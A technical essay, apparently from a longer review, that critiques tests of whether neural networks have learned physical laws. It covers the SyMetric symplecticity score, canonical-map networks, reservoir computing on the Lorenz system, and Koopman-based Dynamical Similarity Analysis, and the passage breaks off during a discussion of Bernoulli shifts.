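For the mass-spring and the pendulum, JAJᵀ always has the right form, aA for some factor a, whatever F is. This is because transposing JAJᵀ reverses its sign, and every 2 × 2 matrix with that property is a multiple of A. The appendix to *SyMetric* works this out for a two-dimensional latent space and obtains a²I for the product. The transposition argument extends the result to any number of latent dimensions. So for these two systems, only variation in a can raise Sym.

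Higgins and colleagues set c to 1 divided by the average of a² along a trajectory, which makes Sym half the squared relative spread of a². The threshold of 0.05 therefore allows a spread of 32% in a², or about 16% in a.

If F is linear, a is constant and Sym is exactly 0, so whether a network passes depends only on R². This is legitimate, because every invertible linear map of one position and one momentum is canonical up to scale, but it makes the R² threshold important. The original HGN predicted the mass-spring for fewer than 6 steps, yet its polynomial scores were 0.0 for Sym and 0.86 for R², which is 0.04 short of a pass.

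A more serious gap arises because Higgins and colleagues calculate c separately for each trajectory. They do this because in some datasets the mass changes between trajectories and the network may use different units each time, which their appendix says they chose not to penalise. A map that stretches area equally all along an orbit, but by different amounts on different orbits, therefore also scores 0. The smooth conjugacy between the cubic oscillator and the pendulum is such a map, so a network that followed the cubic oscillator's law could pass the test for the pendulum's law.

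Using one scale for all orbits would only partly help. If we spread the orbits evenly by enclosed area, the formulas for the two oscillators give a Sym of about 0.1 for swings with periods up to 10, which fails. For periods up to 8, which includes swings out to 107°, they give about 0.03, which passes. Comparing energies would work better. The derivation assumes K(S) = cH(F(S)), but the procedure never checks it. For one position and one momentum, if a single c satisfies this equation on all orbits and R² is perfect, then a must be constant.

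Higgins and colleagues report that the scale was in practice the same for all trajectories on datasets with fixed constants, so the gap in the test probably didn't affect those results. On datasets with varying constants, the test can't distinguish a harmless change of units from a wrong relation between orbits.

### Storing the time

Higgins and colleagues give an example of a model that could reproduce a video without learning its dynamics. Its latent positions are the position, the velocity and the time, its latent momenta are all zero, and its energy is the momentum paired with the time. Under Hamilton's equations, the time then grows steadily and nothing else changes. A powerful enough decoder could draw every frame correctly from these numbers, and a powerful enough F could reach an R² of 1.

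This model fails the Sym test. F depends only on latent positions, so its derivatives with respect to momenta are zero. Each term of JAJᵀ multiplies a position derivative by a momentum derivative, so the whole matrix is zero and no rescaling can make it equal A.

A small change to the cheat could defeat the test. Suppose the model stores the time as a position and the pendulum's energy as the matching momentum, and uses that momentum as its learned energy. This is the clock from the pendulum section, with its area-preserving map, so R² is 1, Sym is 0, and the comparison of energies also succeeds. Only the limited complexity of F prevents this, because neither a polynomial of degree 5 nor a network with four units per layer can follow a sine wave through many swings. A more flexible F would therefore weaken the test.

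### Several positions and momenta

With more than one position, JAJᵀ can have the wrong form, and the product test misses some of these errors. BBᵀ equals the identity for every antisymmetric matrix B that preserves lengths, and in four or more dimensions there are infinitely many such matrices besides A and -A. In four dimensions, one of them pairs the two positions with each other and the two momenta with each other.

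An incorrect model can produce such a matrix. Suppose two uncoupled oscillators have energies H₁ and H₂, and a network has learned the energy H₁ - H₂, so its second oscillator runs backwards. F can correct this by reversing the second momentum, after which both motions are correct and R² is 1. B then has the correct sign for the first oscillator and the wrong sign for the second, but the product removes both signs, so Sym is 0. The network's law still isn't canonically equivalent to the true one. *Neural Vector Field Transformations* (He, 2026) notes that a symplectic map can't change the direction in which an oscillation turns relative to the symplectic form. Reversing the sign of the whole energy doesn't help, because it reverses both oscillators. Comparing cB with A and with -A separately would avoid the problem. The appendix treats only one position and one momentum, and it gives no reason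 other than the sign for preferring the product.

The fixed threshold can also be too lenient for large systems, because Sym averages over all entries of the matrix, and most entries of a large identity matrix are zero. A product matrix of zeros would score 0.5 in two dimensions, 0.25 in four and 0.03 in 32. Higgins and colleagues give 32 as the dimension of the 16-particle system, for which both HGN and HGN++ scored 0.02 although the neural-network F explained none of the variance. A map that is canonical for one position and its momentum, with the other 15 pairs contributing nothing, would also score 0.03 and satisfy the threshold. For the four-dimensional two-body system, the neural-network score of 0.22 is hardly better than the 0.25 for a matrix of zeros.

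Even a perfect model might fail the test, because Higgins and colleagues standardise the trajectories before they fit F, which normally means dividing each variable by its spread. If they then compute the Jacobian in the standardised variables, each position-momentum pair has its own scale, and a single c can't correct for all of them. In a system with two positions where one pair's scale is twice the other's, a perfect model would score 0.07.

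### Where the coordinate map comes from

The test needs the true states, so the video usually has to come from a simulation. The polynomial version needs true states from only 100 trajectories of 60 steps. Measuring valid prediction time requires no true states but much longer videos.

F can easily overfit. In one comparison, Higgins and colleagues fitted both versions of F to the same small set of states from one model. Sym was 0.0001 with the polynomial and 0.38 with the neural network, which had learned an unnecessarily complicated map. They therefore trained the neural-network version on at least 640 times as much data, but the two versions still give different results in the table. On the pendulum, R² was 0.54 with the neural network and 0.96 with the polynomial. The neural network may have been too small, with four hidden layers of four units. The polynomial may also have overfitted,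 since it has degree 5 in seven variables, and so 792 coefficients, and they fitted it to samples of five trajectories, or 300 states. They reduced this risk with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.

More data won't remove another source of error, because the latent states that occur fill only a thin surface in the 32-dimensional latent space. The data determine F on that surface, but J also contains derivatives in directions that leave it. Suppose, for example, that the latent pair Q₁, P₁ matches the true q and p exactly and that a spare pair Q₂, P₂ is always zero. The map q = Q₁ + Q₂, p = P₁ + Q₁P₂ then makes the same predictions as q = Q₁, p = P₁, but its factor a is 1 + Q₁ instead of 1, so Sym rises. Higgins and colleagues reduce the problem with the penalty on coefficients and, where possible, by dropping uninformative latent numbers.

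Fitting the map in the opposite direction would avoid this problem, because a map G from true states to latent states has derivatives only along the surface. The matching condition is that the Jacobian N of G satisfies NᵀAN = A up to a scale factor. *Reduced-order modeling of Hamiltonian dynamics based on symplectic neural networks* (2025) calls a map that satisfies this condition without a scale factor a symplectic embedding, and uses it to represent large mechanical systems by smaller ones.

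Higgins and colleagues proposed another improvement: using only functions F that are symplectic by construction. R² would then be the single score, and it could be high only if a canonical map fits.

### Building maps that are always canonical

Methods for building such functions already existed. Bondesan and Lamacraft (2019), in *Learning Symmetries of Classical Integrable Systems*, stacked simple layers, each of which is canonical for every setting of its parameters. The whole stack is then canonical too, because one canonical transformation followed by another is again canonical. A block has three layers:

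- A coupling layer leaves q alone and replaces p by p + ∇V(q), where a neural network supplies the gradient of V. With one position this is a shear, which slides each vertical line of the (q, p) plane along itself and so preserves area. With several positions the added term has to be a gradient.
- A linear layer applies a symplectic matrix, which mixes positions with momenta so that the next coupling layer acts on all of them.
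- A centring layer shifts all values by constants. Networks usually also divide by the spread at this point, but that would change areas.

*Symplectic Normal Coordinates Flow for Generative Modeling of Hamiltonian Systems* (2026) lists two other ways to construct canonical maps: using generating functions, which may give maps without an inverse, and integrating a learned Hamiltonian. It also describes SympNets, a family of layered networks that are similar to Bondesan and Lamacraft's and can approximate every symplectic map.

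Bondesan and Lamacraft looked for action and angle coordinates, in which a trajectory traces a circle in each plane of position and momentum. They therefore trained a symplectic map to keep the radii of these circles constant along the trajectory. Because a symplectic map preserves volume, it can't minimize the loss by shrinking everything to a point, as a map without that constraint could.

The loss doesn't depend on timing. If the radii are constant on every orbit in a region, the energy there can depend only on the actions, so by Hamilton's equations the angles advance at a constant rate. Constant radii on a single orbit don't guarantee this. Bondesan and Lamacraft trained on one trajectory of 128 points for each of three systems with six-dimensional state spaces, and showed circles for all three. The systems were Kepler's problem, Neumann's problem of oscillators confined to a sphere,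 and the Calogero-Moser chain of particles that repel one another with an inverse-square potential. These results show that the layers are flexible enough to map such trajectories to circles, but provide little evidence about whether the maps fit the rest of the state space.

For the Neumann system they also tested the map on trajectories outside the training set. The losses, in units of 10⁻⁵, were 3.7, 12.4 and 23.4 on the training spheres of radius 3, 5 and 7, and 6.5, 23.2, 117.5 and 141.6 on spheres of radius 2, 4, 6 and 8. The map is clearly worse between the trained orbits than on them, since the loss at radius 6 is five times that at radius 7 and more than nine times that at radius 5. They nevertheless regard the losses as the same order of magnitude and conclude that the map generalises.

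They also tried a loss that needs no trajectories. It maps points on circles to physical states and penalises any change in energy as the angle varies. This worked for the Neumann system, but training took longer.

### Learning a canonical map from states without their order

In *Neural Canonical Transformation with Symplectic Flows*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2019) used only point transformations. They used an invertible neural network to compute the new positions from the old ones, which also fixes the new momenta, and required the energy in the new coordinates to be that of independent harmonic oscillators with learned frequencies.

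The map was trained on probabilities instead of motions. When a system is in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature, the probability of finding it in a given state falls exponentially with that state's energy. A canonical map that exactly matches the probabilities of two such systems also matches their energies, up to a constant, and therefore their motions. Training requires either a formula for the energy or a collection of states in any order.

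On a chain of masses joined by springs, the learned frequencies agreed well with the exact ones, especially at low frequencies. The method also worked on alanine dipeptide, a small molecule whose slow motion consists mainly of twisting about two bonds. Li and colleagues shuffled 250,000 simulated snapshots of the molecule, so the network received no information about time. The snapshots did not include momenta, so they drew momenta at random from the distribution that the temperature implies. The two slowest learned coordinates were closely related to the two twisting angles.

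The latent oscillators can rarely match the real dynamics exactly. Li and colleagues point out that only an integrable system can be transformed into a set of independent oscillators, and they don't expect the latent oscillators to replace the real dynamics. Even the pendulum, which is integrable, doesn't match an oscillator with a fixed frequency, because its period depends on the size of the swing.

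In another experiment, they applied the method to still images of handwritten digits, treating the brightness of each pixel as a position and adding random momenta. The network learned a range of frequencies, and a classifier that used only the slowest coordinates, at most 35 of the 784, recognised about 97% of the digits. But nothing in the images moves, so a low frequency here means only that a feature varies widely across the collection. A canonical map with plausible frequencies is therefore not evidence of a dynamical law unless somebody also compares it with real motion.

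### Later work

The strongest case for requiring F to be symplectic comes from an experiment by He, which started from two independent oscillators whose springs stiffen as they stretch and disguised them with a nonlinear canonical transformation that mixed all four variables. He then trained two invertible networks of similar size, only one of them symplectic by construction, to turn the disguised equations into action and angle coordinates and learn how frequency depends on action.

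| Median error | Symplectic network | Unconstrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of the two oscillators | 0.05% and 0.08% | 0.27% and 0.28% |
| Actions of the two oscillators | 0.2% and 0.2% | 10.2% and 26.8% |

The unconstrained network reproduced the frequency of each orbit but not the enclosed areas, as we would expect from the comparison of the pendulum with the cubic oscillator. Its learned frequency curve compensates for the stretched areas. The symplectic result held for three random starts.

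He also shows that the search for F can fail even when a suitable map exists. Both of his networks preserve orientation, so if the reference oscillation initially turns the wrong way, training has to slow it to a standstill before reversing it, and may never succeed. A test with symplectic maps therefore needs at least two attempts, one with the latent momenta as they are and one with all their signs reversed. A low R² after a failed search is weak evidence against the network. Other work has met similar difficulties. *Discovery of Symbolic Hamiltonian Expressions with Buckingham-Symplectic Networks* (2026) computes the actions before training the map, on the grounds that the loss otherwise leaves too many unknowns to find the true transformation. In *Reveal normal form structure for nonlinear map in accelerator beam physics* (2026), a learned map turned particle orbits into near-circles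 at small and moderate amplitudes but did noticeably worse at the largest ones.

In these studies, the maps simplify a system whose states or equations are available. Higgins and colleagues proposed using such maps to compare a network's latent state with the true one. This raises a further problem, because the two states can differ in dimension, while an invertible symplectic network has as many outputs as inputs. The investigator would have to choose which latent pairs to compare or use a symplectic embedding.

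In *LeHami*, Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a network to learn mechanics from video by predicting latent states without generating frames. It advances each state by a symplectic step. On video of a frictionless pendulum, its angle error after 30 steps was 0.46 radians, compared with 1.07 and 1.15 for two unconstrained predictors that used the same encoder. For two bodies under gravity, its position error after 70 steps was larger than theirs, at 0.42 compared with 0.15 and 0.18.

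Yalovetzky and colleagues cite *SyMetric* but evaluate their network mainly by reading positions and velocities from the latent state. They state that nothing in training ties the learned energy to the physical energy. The network's step is symplectic for any parameters, even random ones, so its being symplectic isn't evidence that the map from latent to true states is canonical.

For their pendulum, that map would be simple to test. The network uses the rate of change of the latent position as the latent momentum. Let v(q) be the distance the latent position moves per unit of angle when the pendulum is at angle q. If we measure the pendulum's momentum by its angular velocity, the map multiplies the area of a small patch of states near q by v(q)². For a pendulum of fixed length and mass, the map is therefore canonical up to scale exactly when v(q) is the same at every angle. Anyone with labelled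 frames could check this without fitting F.

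## Reservoir networks trained on the Lorenz system

In the video experiments, researchers fitted a map between latent and true states and then checked its properties. For one type of recurrent network, there are theorems that say when such a map exists and when it makes the network's internal dynamics conjugate to the system behind the training data. The usual test case is the Lorenz system,

x' = 10(y - x), y' = x(28 - z) - y, z' = xy - 8z/3.

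The network is a reservoir network, and the variety used here is also known as an echo state network. It has hundreds or thousands of neurons with random connections that training never changes. If r is the list of activations and uₖ the reading at step k, then

rₖ = tanh(W rₖ₋₁ + c uₖ + b),

where W, c and b are random and fixed. The prediction of the next reading is a·rₖ, and training fits only the output weights a, by linear regression. To forecast further ahead, we feed each prediction back in place of the next reading. From then on the network runs alone, and r is the state of a dynamical system of its own.

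### A copy that exists before training

If two copies of the network start in different states and receive the same readings, they approach each other when W shrinks all differences, since tanh never enlarges a difference. Eventually the network's state depends only on the readings so far. The Lorenz equations can be run backwards, so the present Lorenz state s determines all past readings, and the network's state becomes a function of s, r = E(s). This is called generalised synchronisation.

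If E is one-to-one and continuous on the attractor, the driven network's states move exactly as the Lorenz states do, in different coordinates. But this is true even before training fits the output weights, and the motion comes from the Lorenz system, just as it came from the pendulum for a network that only stores its last few readings.

The driven state can contain useful information about a variable the network never received. Hart (2021), in *Reservoir Computing with Dynamical Systems*, drove 300 random neurons with readings of x alone, taken every 0.01 time units. A linear readout of the activations gave a good approximation of z.

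A reservoir can also have more than one synchronisation. A single neuron with the rule tanh(2r + u) and a weak oscillating input settles into one of two responses, near -0.96 or near 0.96, depending on where it starts. Hart describes a reservoir with eight such responses when driven by Lorenz readings. A coordinate map fitted to the network's states in one response may fail in the other seven.

### What the theorems require

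Hart, Hook and Dawes (2019), in *Embedding and Approximation Theorems for Echo State Networks*, consider a smooth, invertible rule g on a compact manifold of dimension m, which is a bounded smooth space without edges, such as a sphere. They state three main results:

- **Smooth synchronisation.** Let ‖W‖ be the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. If ‖W‖ is less than 1 and less than 1/‖Dg⁻¹‖, where ‖Dg⁻¹‖ is the largest stretching by the inverse of g, then E exists and is continuously differentiable.
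- **Embedding.** With at least 2m + 1 neurons, a typical measurement and mild conditions on periodic points, random weights have a positive probability of making E an embedding, which means that E is one-to-one and its inverse is also smooth.
- **Conjugacy.** Suppose E is an embedding and g is structurally stable, so that small changes to g give conjugate systems. If we add enough random neurons, then with probability as close to 1 as we like, some choice of output weights gives the self-running network an attracting copy of the manifold, on which its dynamics are topologically conjugate to g.

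The condition on ‖W‖ requires the network's memory of past states to fade faster than the physical system contracts. Each step multiplies the slope of E by at most ‖W‖ times the stretching of g⁻¹, and if this product exceeds 1, E may be continuous but not differentiable. Near its rest point at the origin, the Lorenz system contracts at a rate of 22.8 in one direction. For steps of 0.01, the theorem therefore requires ‖W‖ to be below 0.80. In Hart's experiment ‖W‖ was 1, but the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so E may still have been smooth.

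The positive probability in the embedding theorem could be very small. Hart and colleagues prove the theorem by finding one network that works and showing that all networks with nearly the same weights also work. Their example is a chain of neurons, each passing its reading to the next, so it is effectively a delay embedding. They conjecture that the probability is 1. Hart's thesis proves that E is generically an embedding when the network is linear.

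The conjugacy theorem doesn't apply to the Lorenz system, because the system isn't structurally stable. If we sample a flow at fixed intervals, the motion on any periodic orbit becomes a rotation of a circle, and a tiny change in speed changes the angle of that rotation, which is enough to break the conjugacy. Even orbital equivalence, which ignores timing, can fail after a tiny change. One trajectory leaves the origin on each side, and orbital equivalence preserves the order in which it then visits the two wings. John Guckenheimer and Robert Williams proved in the 1970s, for a geometric model of the attractor, that arbitrarily small changes to the equations can alter this order. A small change preserves only the existence of a chaotic attractor of the same general kind, although Hart writes of the structural stability of the Lorenz system.

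Even an excellent network is therefore unlikely to be exactly conjugate to the Lorenz system. Hart and colleagues also note that the attractor is a fractal, not a manifold, and that regression is not guaranteed to find the output weights that they prove exist. Regression reduces the average squared error along the training trajectory, but the theorem requires predictions whose values and slopes are accurate everywhere on the manifold.

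The proof of the conjugacy theorem also appears to have a gap. Hart and colleagues compare the network with a target rule that pulls nearby states onto the copy of the manifold. They show that the two rules nearly agree along the copy and conclude that the rules and their slopes nearly agree in a neighbourhood of it. This doesn't follow, because two rules can agree along a surface while one attracts nearby states and the other repels them. Hart's thesis contains the same step.

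### When the copy is unstable

Lu, Hunt and Ott (2018), in *Attractor Reconstruction by Machine Learning*, treat this attraction as a separate condition. In their account, good short-term forecasts require the network to synchronise, E to keep enough information to recover the readings, and training to find accurate output weights. Correct long-term behaviour also requires the copy of the attractor to be stable when the network runs on its own predictions.

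They trained a reservoir of 2,000 neurons on 60 time units of all three Lorenz coordinates. They repeated the training with the same random connections but changed the input strength, the factor that multiplies every reading. With strengths of 0.012 and 0.014, the forecasts were similarly good for about 10 time units. After that, the network with strength 0.014 continued to behave like the Lorenz system. The network with strength 0.012 drifted to a periodic orbit that isn't on the Lorenz attractor, where the peaks of z alternate between two values.

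Lu and colleagues computed Lyapunov exponents to predict such failures. They kept the network close to the copy of the attractor by driving it with real readings, and calculated how small displacements would grow if the network ran on its own predictions. Some of these exponents describe displacements along the copy and should match those of the Lorenz system. The others, called transverse exponents, describe displacements away from the copy. The largest transverse exponent changed sign at an input strength of about 0.013.

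They checked this against the network's behaviour. At each moment they translated the network's velocity into Lorenz coordinates and compared it with the velocity given by the Lorenz equations at the network's translated state. This is the velocity form of the conjugacy condition, with the network's own output as the coordinate map. They counted a network as escaped if the difference exceeded a fixed threshold within 800 time units. Networks escaped at exactly the input strengths where the transverse exponent was positive.

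Training on the attractor determines the effect of the output weights there but only partly constrains it elsewhere. Penalizing large output weights helped in this experiment. With the penalty, the average transverse exponent of ten random networks was negative for all input strengths from 0.05 to 0.5. Without it, the exponents were higher on average and varied much more between networks.

### Invariants of the network's attractor

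Hart and colleagues trained a 300-neuron network on x alone, then let it run on its own and compared it with the Lorenz system. They had adjusted the settings by hand until the output looked right. The multipliers in the table are calculated for steps of 0.01, and the angle is the rotation per step.

| Quantity | Lorenz system | Self-running network |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Lyapunov exponent | 0.906 | good agreement |
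| Next exponent | 0 | good agreement |
| Third exponent | -14.57 | clear disagreement |
| Multipliers at the rest point inside a wing | 0.871, and a pair of size 1.0009 at ±5.8° | three of 300 eigenvalues appear to overlap with them |
| Long-lived loops in the attractor | 2 | 2 |

Matching the exponent of 0 shows little, because any chaotic flow has a zero exponent for displacements along the direction of motion. The match at 0.906 is the informative one, since it means that the network's small errors grow at the right average rate.

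Hart has no satisfactory explanation for the disagreement in the third exponent, but it may be partly due to listing the exponents from largest to smallest. A network of 300 neurons has 300 exponents, and only three can correspond to the Lorenz system. If the network contracts more slowly than 14.57 in some transverse direction, the exponent for that direction comes third and the Lorenz value appears further down. In the networks of Lu and colleagues, the third exponent was transverse.

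The extra exponents also affect estimates of the attractor's dimension. The Kaplan–Yorke formula gives 2 + 0.906/14.57 = 2.06 for the Lorenz attractor. For a network with the same first two exponents and a transverse exponent of -3, it would give 2.30. The increase could be real, because topological conjugacy doesn't preserve fractal dimension, and a slowly contracting network can make E so rough that the copy has a higher fractal dimension than the original.

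A topological conjugacy doesn't necessarily preserve Lyapunov exponents either, although Hart and colleagues call them topological invariants. Lu and colleagues point out that the exponents carry over if E is one-to-one and differentiable, but the conjugacy theorem guarantees only a topological conjugacy. The exponents may therefore differ even for a system that satisfies all the theorem's assumptions, and the wrong third exponent doesn't rule out a topological conjugacy.

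The multipliers at the rest point are a sharper test in principle, but Hart and colleagues compared them on a plot. The Lorenz trajectory spirals slowly away from the rest point, growing by about 6% per circuit, so the multipliers are only 0.09% larger than 1 in magnitude. A slow inward spiral would look the same on a plot of the whole unit disc, but it would make the rest point stable and give the network an attractor that the Lorenz system lacks. An eigenvalue near 0.871 could also be a coincidence, since the network has 297 others inside the unit circle.

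They used persistent homology to count loops. This method joins all recorded points closer than some distance, fills in the resulting triangles, and records how long each loop stays open as the distance grows. Loops that close quickly count as noise. The Lorenz data, the driven network and the self-running network each had two lasting loops. This confirms the shape of the attractor but does not test the motion on it. A periodic orbit shaped like a figure eight could pass, and so could a network that circled the wings at half speed.

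Comparing periodic orbits would be a more demanding test. All periodic orbits in the Lorenz attractor are unstable, and each should survive a small enough change to the equations. A good network should therefore contain close copies of the short orbits, with nearly the same periods, and any missing orbits should be long. The stable orbit that Lu and colleagues found at strength 0.012 is a clear failure on this test.

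### States outside the training data

Hart and colleagues found a rest point in the hole at the centre of a wing, which the training trajectory circles but never enters. They take this as evidence that the network generalised to an unseen region. It is not very surprising that the network has some rest point there. If the motion around the hole continues smoothly inwards on a surface, there must be one, because every flow that circles the edge of a disc has a rest point inside. The position and multipliers of the rest point they found are better evidence, as far as we can judge them from the plot.

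The Lorenz system has a single attractor that draws in nearly all trajectories, so it is a fairly easy test of generalisation. *Learning Beyond Experience* (2025) uses a pendulum that swings above three magnets and comes to rest at one of them. The starting states that lead to a given magnet form its basin of attraction. Reservoir networks trained on trajectories from a single basin had to predict where a new trajectory would end from its first 100 readings. In many scenarios they did about as well as networks trained on all three basins.

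This is stronger evidence than matching invariants on one attractor, because the network has to produce resting places where no training trajectory ends. However, a trajectory can swing past other magnets before it stops, so the training data may include many states near those magnets. From some starting states, the networks also predicted convergence to a spurious attractor, where the real pendulum never comes to rest. Even orbital equivalence preserves the number of attractors, so a network with a spurious attractor can't be equivalent to the pendulum on the whole state space, however accurate it is within the basin it was trained on.

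Predicting what happens when the law itself changes is harder. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) defines this task as generalising to regimes that aren't topologically equivalent to any in the training data. For example, if we change the 28 in the Lorenz equations to 20, the chaos eventually dies out and trajectories settle at a rest point inside one of the wings. A network that receives this constant as an input, but was trained only on chaotic cases, would have to make its unstable rest points stable at the right value.

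## Comparing recurrent networks through linear operators

The Lorenz tests compared a network with a law one invariant at a time. Another approach uses the Koopman operator to compare the two rules as wholes, without first searching for a coordinate map. This operator describes any dynamical system, even a nonlinear one, by a linear rule. But it acts on measurements of the state instead of the state itself, and there are infinitely many possible measurements.

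### The Koopman operator

A measurement v assigns a number to each state. The Koopman operator K of a map f turns v into the measurement whose value at x is the value that v will have one step later:

(Kv)(x) = v(f(x)).

K is linear because adding two measurements and then waiting a step gives the same result as waiting first and then adding. For example, under the nonlinear map that sends (x, y) to (0.9x, 0.5y + x²), one step changes the measurement x to 0.9x, y to 0.5y + x², and x² to 0.81x². On these three measurements, K is the matrix with rows (0.9, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 1) and (0, 0, 0.81), so a 3 × 3 matrix predicts a nonlinear system exactly. Most systems have no such convenient finite set of measurements, so in practice the matrix is an approximation.

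An eigenfunction is a measurement that K only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. In the example, x is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.9, and x² is one with eigenvalue 0.81. In general, the product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue is the product of their eigenvalues.

Now suppose that h is a conjugacy from a system with map f to one with map g. Any measurement v of the second system gives a measurement v(h(x)) of the first. Write C for the operator that takes v to v(h(x)). Applying C and then the first system's Koopman operator gives v(h(f(x))). Applying the second system's Koopman operator and then C gives v(g(h(x))). The conjugacy condition makes these equal, so

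K_f C = C K_g.

Since h has an inverse, so does C, and K_f = C K_g C⁻¹. The two operators are therefore similar, like two matrices that describe the same linear map in different bases. Redman, Fonoberova and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic (Semi-)Conjugacy via Koopman Operator Theory*, use the same argument to show that the operators have the same eigenvalues. If K_g multiplies φ by λ, then K_f multiplies φ(h(x)) by λ. This relation also holds for a semiconjugacy from a network onto a law, so the law's eigenvalues must appear among the network's.

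### Eigenvalues depend on the measurements allowed

The contractions x → 0.5x and y → 0.8y are topologically conjugate, as are the decay laws x' = -x and y' = -3y. The coordinate map between the contractions keeps the sign of x and raises |x| to the power 0.322, because 0.5^0.322 ≈ 0.8. On smooth measurements, however, the first contraction has eigenvalues 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, ..., with eigenfunctions 1, x, x², x³, .... The second has eigenvalues 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512, ..., and shares only the eigenvalue 1 with the first.

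If we allow all continuous measurements, |x|^s is an eigenfunction for every positive s. Every number between 0 and 1 is then an eigenvalue of both contractions, so the spectrum contains no information about the rate. Koopman eigenvalues can therefore identify a decay rate only if we use only smooth measurements, and in that case smooth conjugacy preserves them but topological conjugacy may not.

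Papers don't always distinguish topological from smooth conjugacy. Redman, Fonoberova and colleagues define conjugacy with a smooth h, but *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* (Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues, 2023) states that two systems converging to stable fixed points are topologically conjugate if and only if their Koopman eigenvalues agree. The two contractions are a counterexample when the measurements are smooth. Replacing "topologically" with "smoothly" fixes only one direction of the claim, because systems with equal eigenvalues may still not be smoothly conjugate when an eigenvalue is repeated, as McSwiggen and Meyer's coupled and uncoupled systems showed.

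### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, turned this theory into a method for comparing recorded systems, Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA). For each system, it goes through the following steps:

1. Build a delay embedding from the recordings, so that each data point lists the measurements at several successive moments.
2. Find the r directions in which these lists vary most, and rescale the data to have equal variance along each of them. This rescaling is known as whitening.
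3. Use linear regression to fit the r × r matrix A that best predicts the next point from the present one. This matrix stands in for the Koopman operator.

The distance between two systems with fitted matrices A₁ and A₂ is then

d = min ‖A₁ - C A₂ C⁻¹‖,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and C ranges over the orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect without changing lengths. A computer finds the minimum by gradient descent.

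Ostrow and colleagues chose orthogonal matrices because this makes d a proper metric on the fitted matrices, which is useful for clustering many networks. They note that searching all invertible matrices is an option if the only goal is to detect conjugacy. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.5) and the one with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.5) describe the same linear system in two sets of coordinates. The distance between them is 0.85 with orthogonal matrices but would be zero with invertible ones. Whitening removes this discrepancy if the two recordings cover corresponding states, because a linear map between two whitened datasets can only be a rotation or reflection.

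Many of the published results use an angular version of the distance, which runs from 0 to π. It divides by the norms of the matrices, so it ignores any common scaling of their eigenvalues. A spiral that shrinks by 5% per step and one that grows by 5% per step have an angular distance of 0 if they turn at the same rate. Yet the first has a stable rest point and the second an unstable one, so they are not even orbitally equivalent. Tests for a known law should therefore use the unscaled distance or also compare the eigenvalues.

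Ostrow and colleagues describe DSA as measuring how far two systems are from being topologically conjugate. But the fitted matrices contain the rates of decay and rotation, so the unscaled distance also reflects differences that don't affect topological conjugacy. In that respect it is closer to a test of smooth conjugacy.

### Experiments on recurrent networks

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 recurrent networks on a memory task. Three input channels occasionally deliver a pulse of 1 or -1, and the network must keep reporting the last pulse on each channel. Earlier work had found that networks of different architectures all solve this task with eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of remembered pulses, arranged like the corners of a cube.

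Procrustes analysis, used as a comparison, rotates one set of trajectories onto another and measures the remaining mismatch in shape. It grouped the networks by architecture. The DSA distances were close to zero, and a classifier that used them predicted a network's architecture only slightly better than chance.

However, all the networks received the same 64 input sequences during the test, and DSA cannot separate a network's own dynamics from those of its input. In *InputDSA*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) point out that similar networks can look different if their inputs differ. By the same reasoning, a shared input may make different networks look similar, so part of the agreement in the memory task may come from the pulses.

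Huang and colleagues' extension of DSA fits separate matrices to the network's internal dynamics and to the effect of its input. They tested it on simulated networks that combined two kinds of internal dynamics with two kinds of response to input. They then scored how cleanly DSA and the extension separated the internal dynamics, with 1 as the best score. In one example, DSA scored 0.6 and the extension scored 0.94.

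In another experiment, Ostrow and colleagues compared three kinds of simple noisy systems that could each decide between two options. One had two stable fixed points, one had a line of fixed points, and one had a single fixed point. They adjusted the inputs until the average trajectories looked the same. DSA separated the three kinds almost perfectly, while Procrustes analysis could not easily do so. This comparison favours DSA, because Procrustes analysis received only the matched averages, while DSA used the noisy individual trials.

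The best evidence comes from a model of how the brain tracks head direction, because the right answers are known. In the model, a bump of activity moves around a ring of neurons. Ostrow and colleagues passed each neuron's recorded activity through an S-shaped function, which bends the ring in the space of activations. Because this function has an inverse, the original and bent versions are conjugate. The angular distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12, even when the bending was strong.

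They then removed neurons to cut the ring open into a line and compared each version with a fully opened one. The distance stayed near 0 while a substantial gap remained and jumped almost to π/2 as the ring closed. DSA thus responded to the change that mattered here, from a line to a ring. These experiments compare networks or models with one another, but the same procedure would work if one of the two systems were a simulated pendulum.

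The original method took between 30 seconds and a few minutes to compare two networks on a graphics processor. At 30 seconds each, comparing all 28,680 pairs of 240 networks would take about ten days. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) introduces a faster version with three alternative ways of searching for C. One allows C to be slightly non-orthogonal during the search and penalises the deviation.

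The faster version also chooses r automatically by discarding directions whose variation is no larger than noise would produce. Behrad and colleagues tested this rule on Lorenz data spread over 128 recorded variables, and it found the correct dimension of 3 as long as the noise was moderate. The distance is unchanged, so any objection to orthogonal alignment still applies.

Other researchers already use DSA. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* uses the average DSA distance between pairs of networks to measure how differently they solve the same task. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* takes a lower score to mean that two systems are closer to being topologically conjugate.

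### Why a small distance doesn't establish conjugacy

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, argue against this interpretation. They show that orthogonal alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for conjugacy.

It is not sufficient because a coordinate map h induces an operator C on measurements, taking v to v(h(x)), that has two properties an orthogonal matrix need not have. C leaves constant measurements unchanged, and it turns the product of two measurements into the product of their translations. An orthogonal matrix can, for example, exchange a constant measurement with one proportional to x, which no relabelling of states can do.

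This problem remains even with the exact, infinite-dimensional operators. Godara and colleagues give an example with two Bernoulli shifts. In both systems, a state is a sequence of symbols that is infinite in both directions, and each step moves the whole sequence one place to the left. One system uses the symbols 0 and 1, and the other uses 0, 1 and 2. Each symbol in a sequence is chosen independently, with equal probability for every option.

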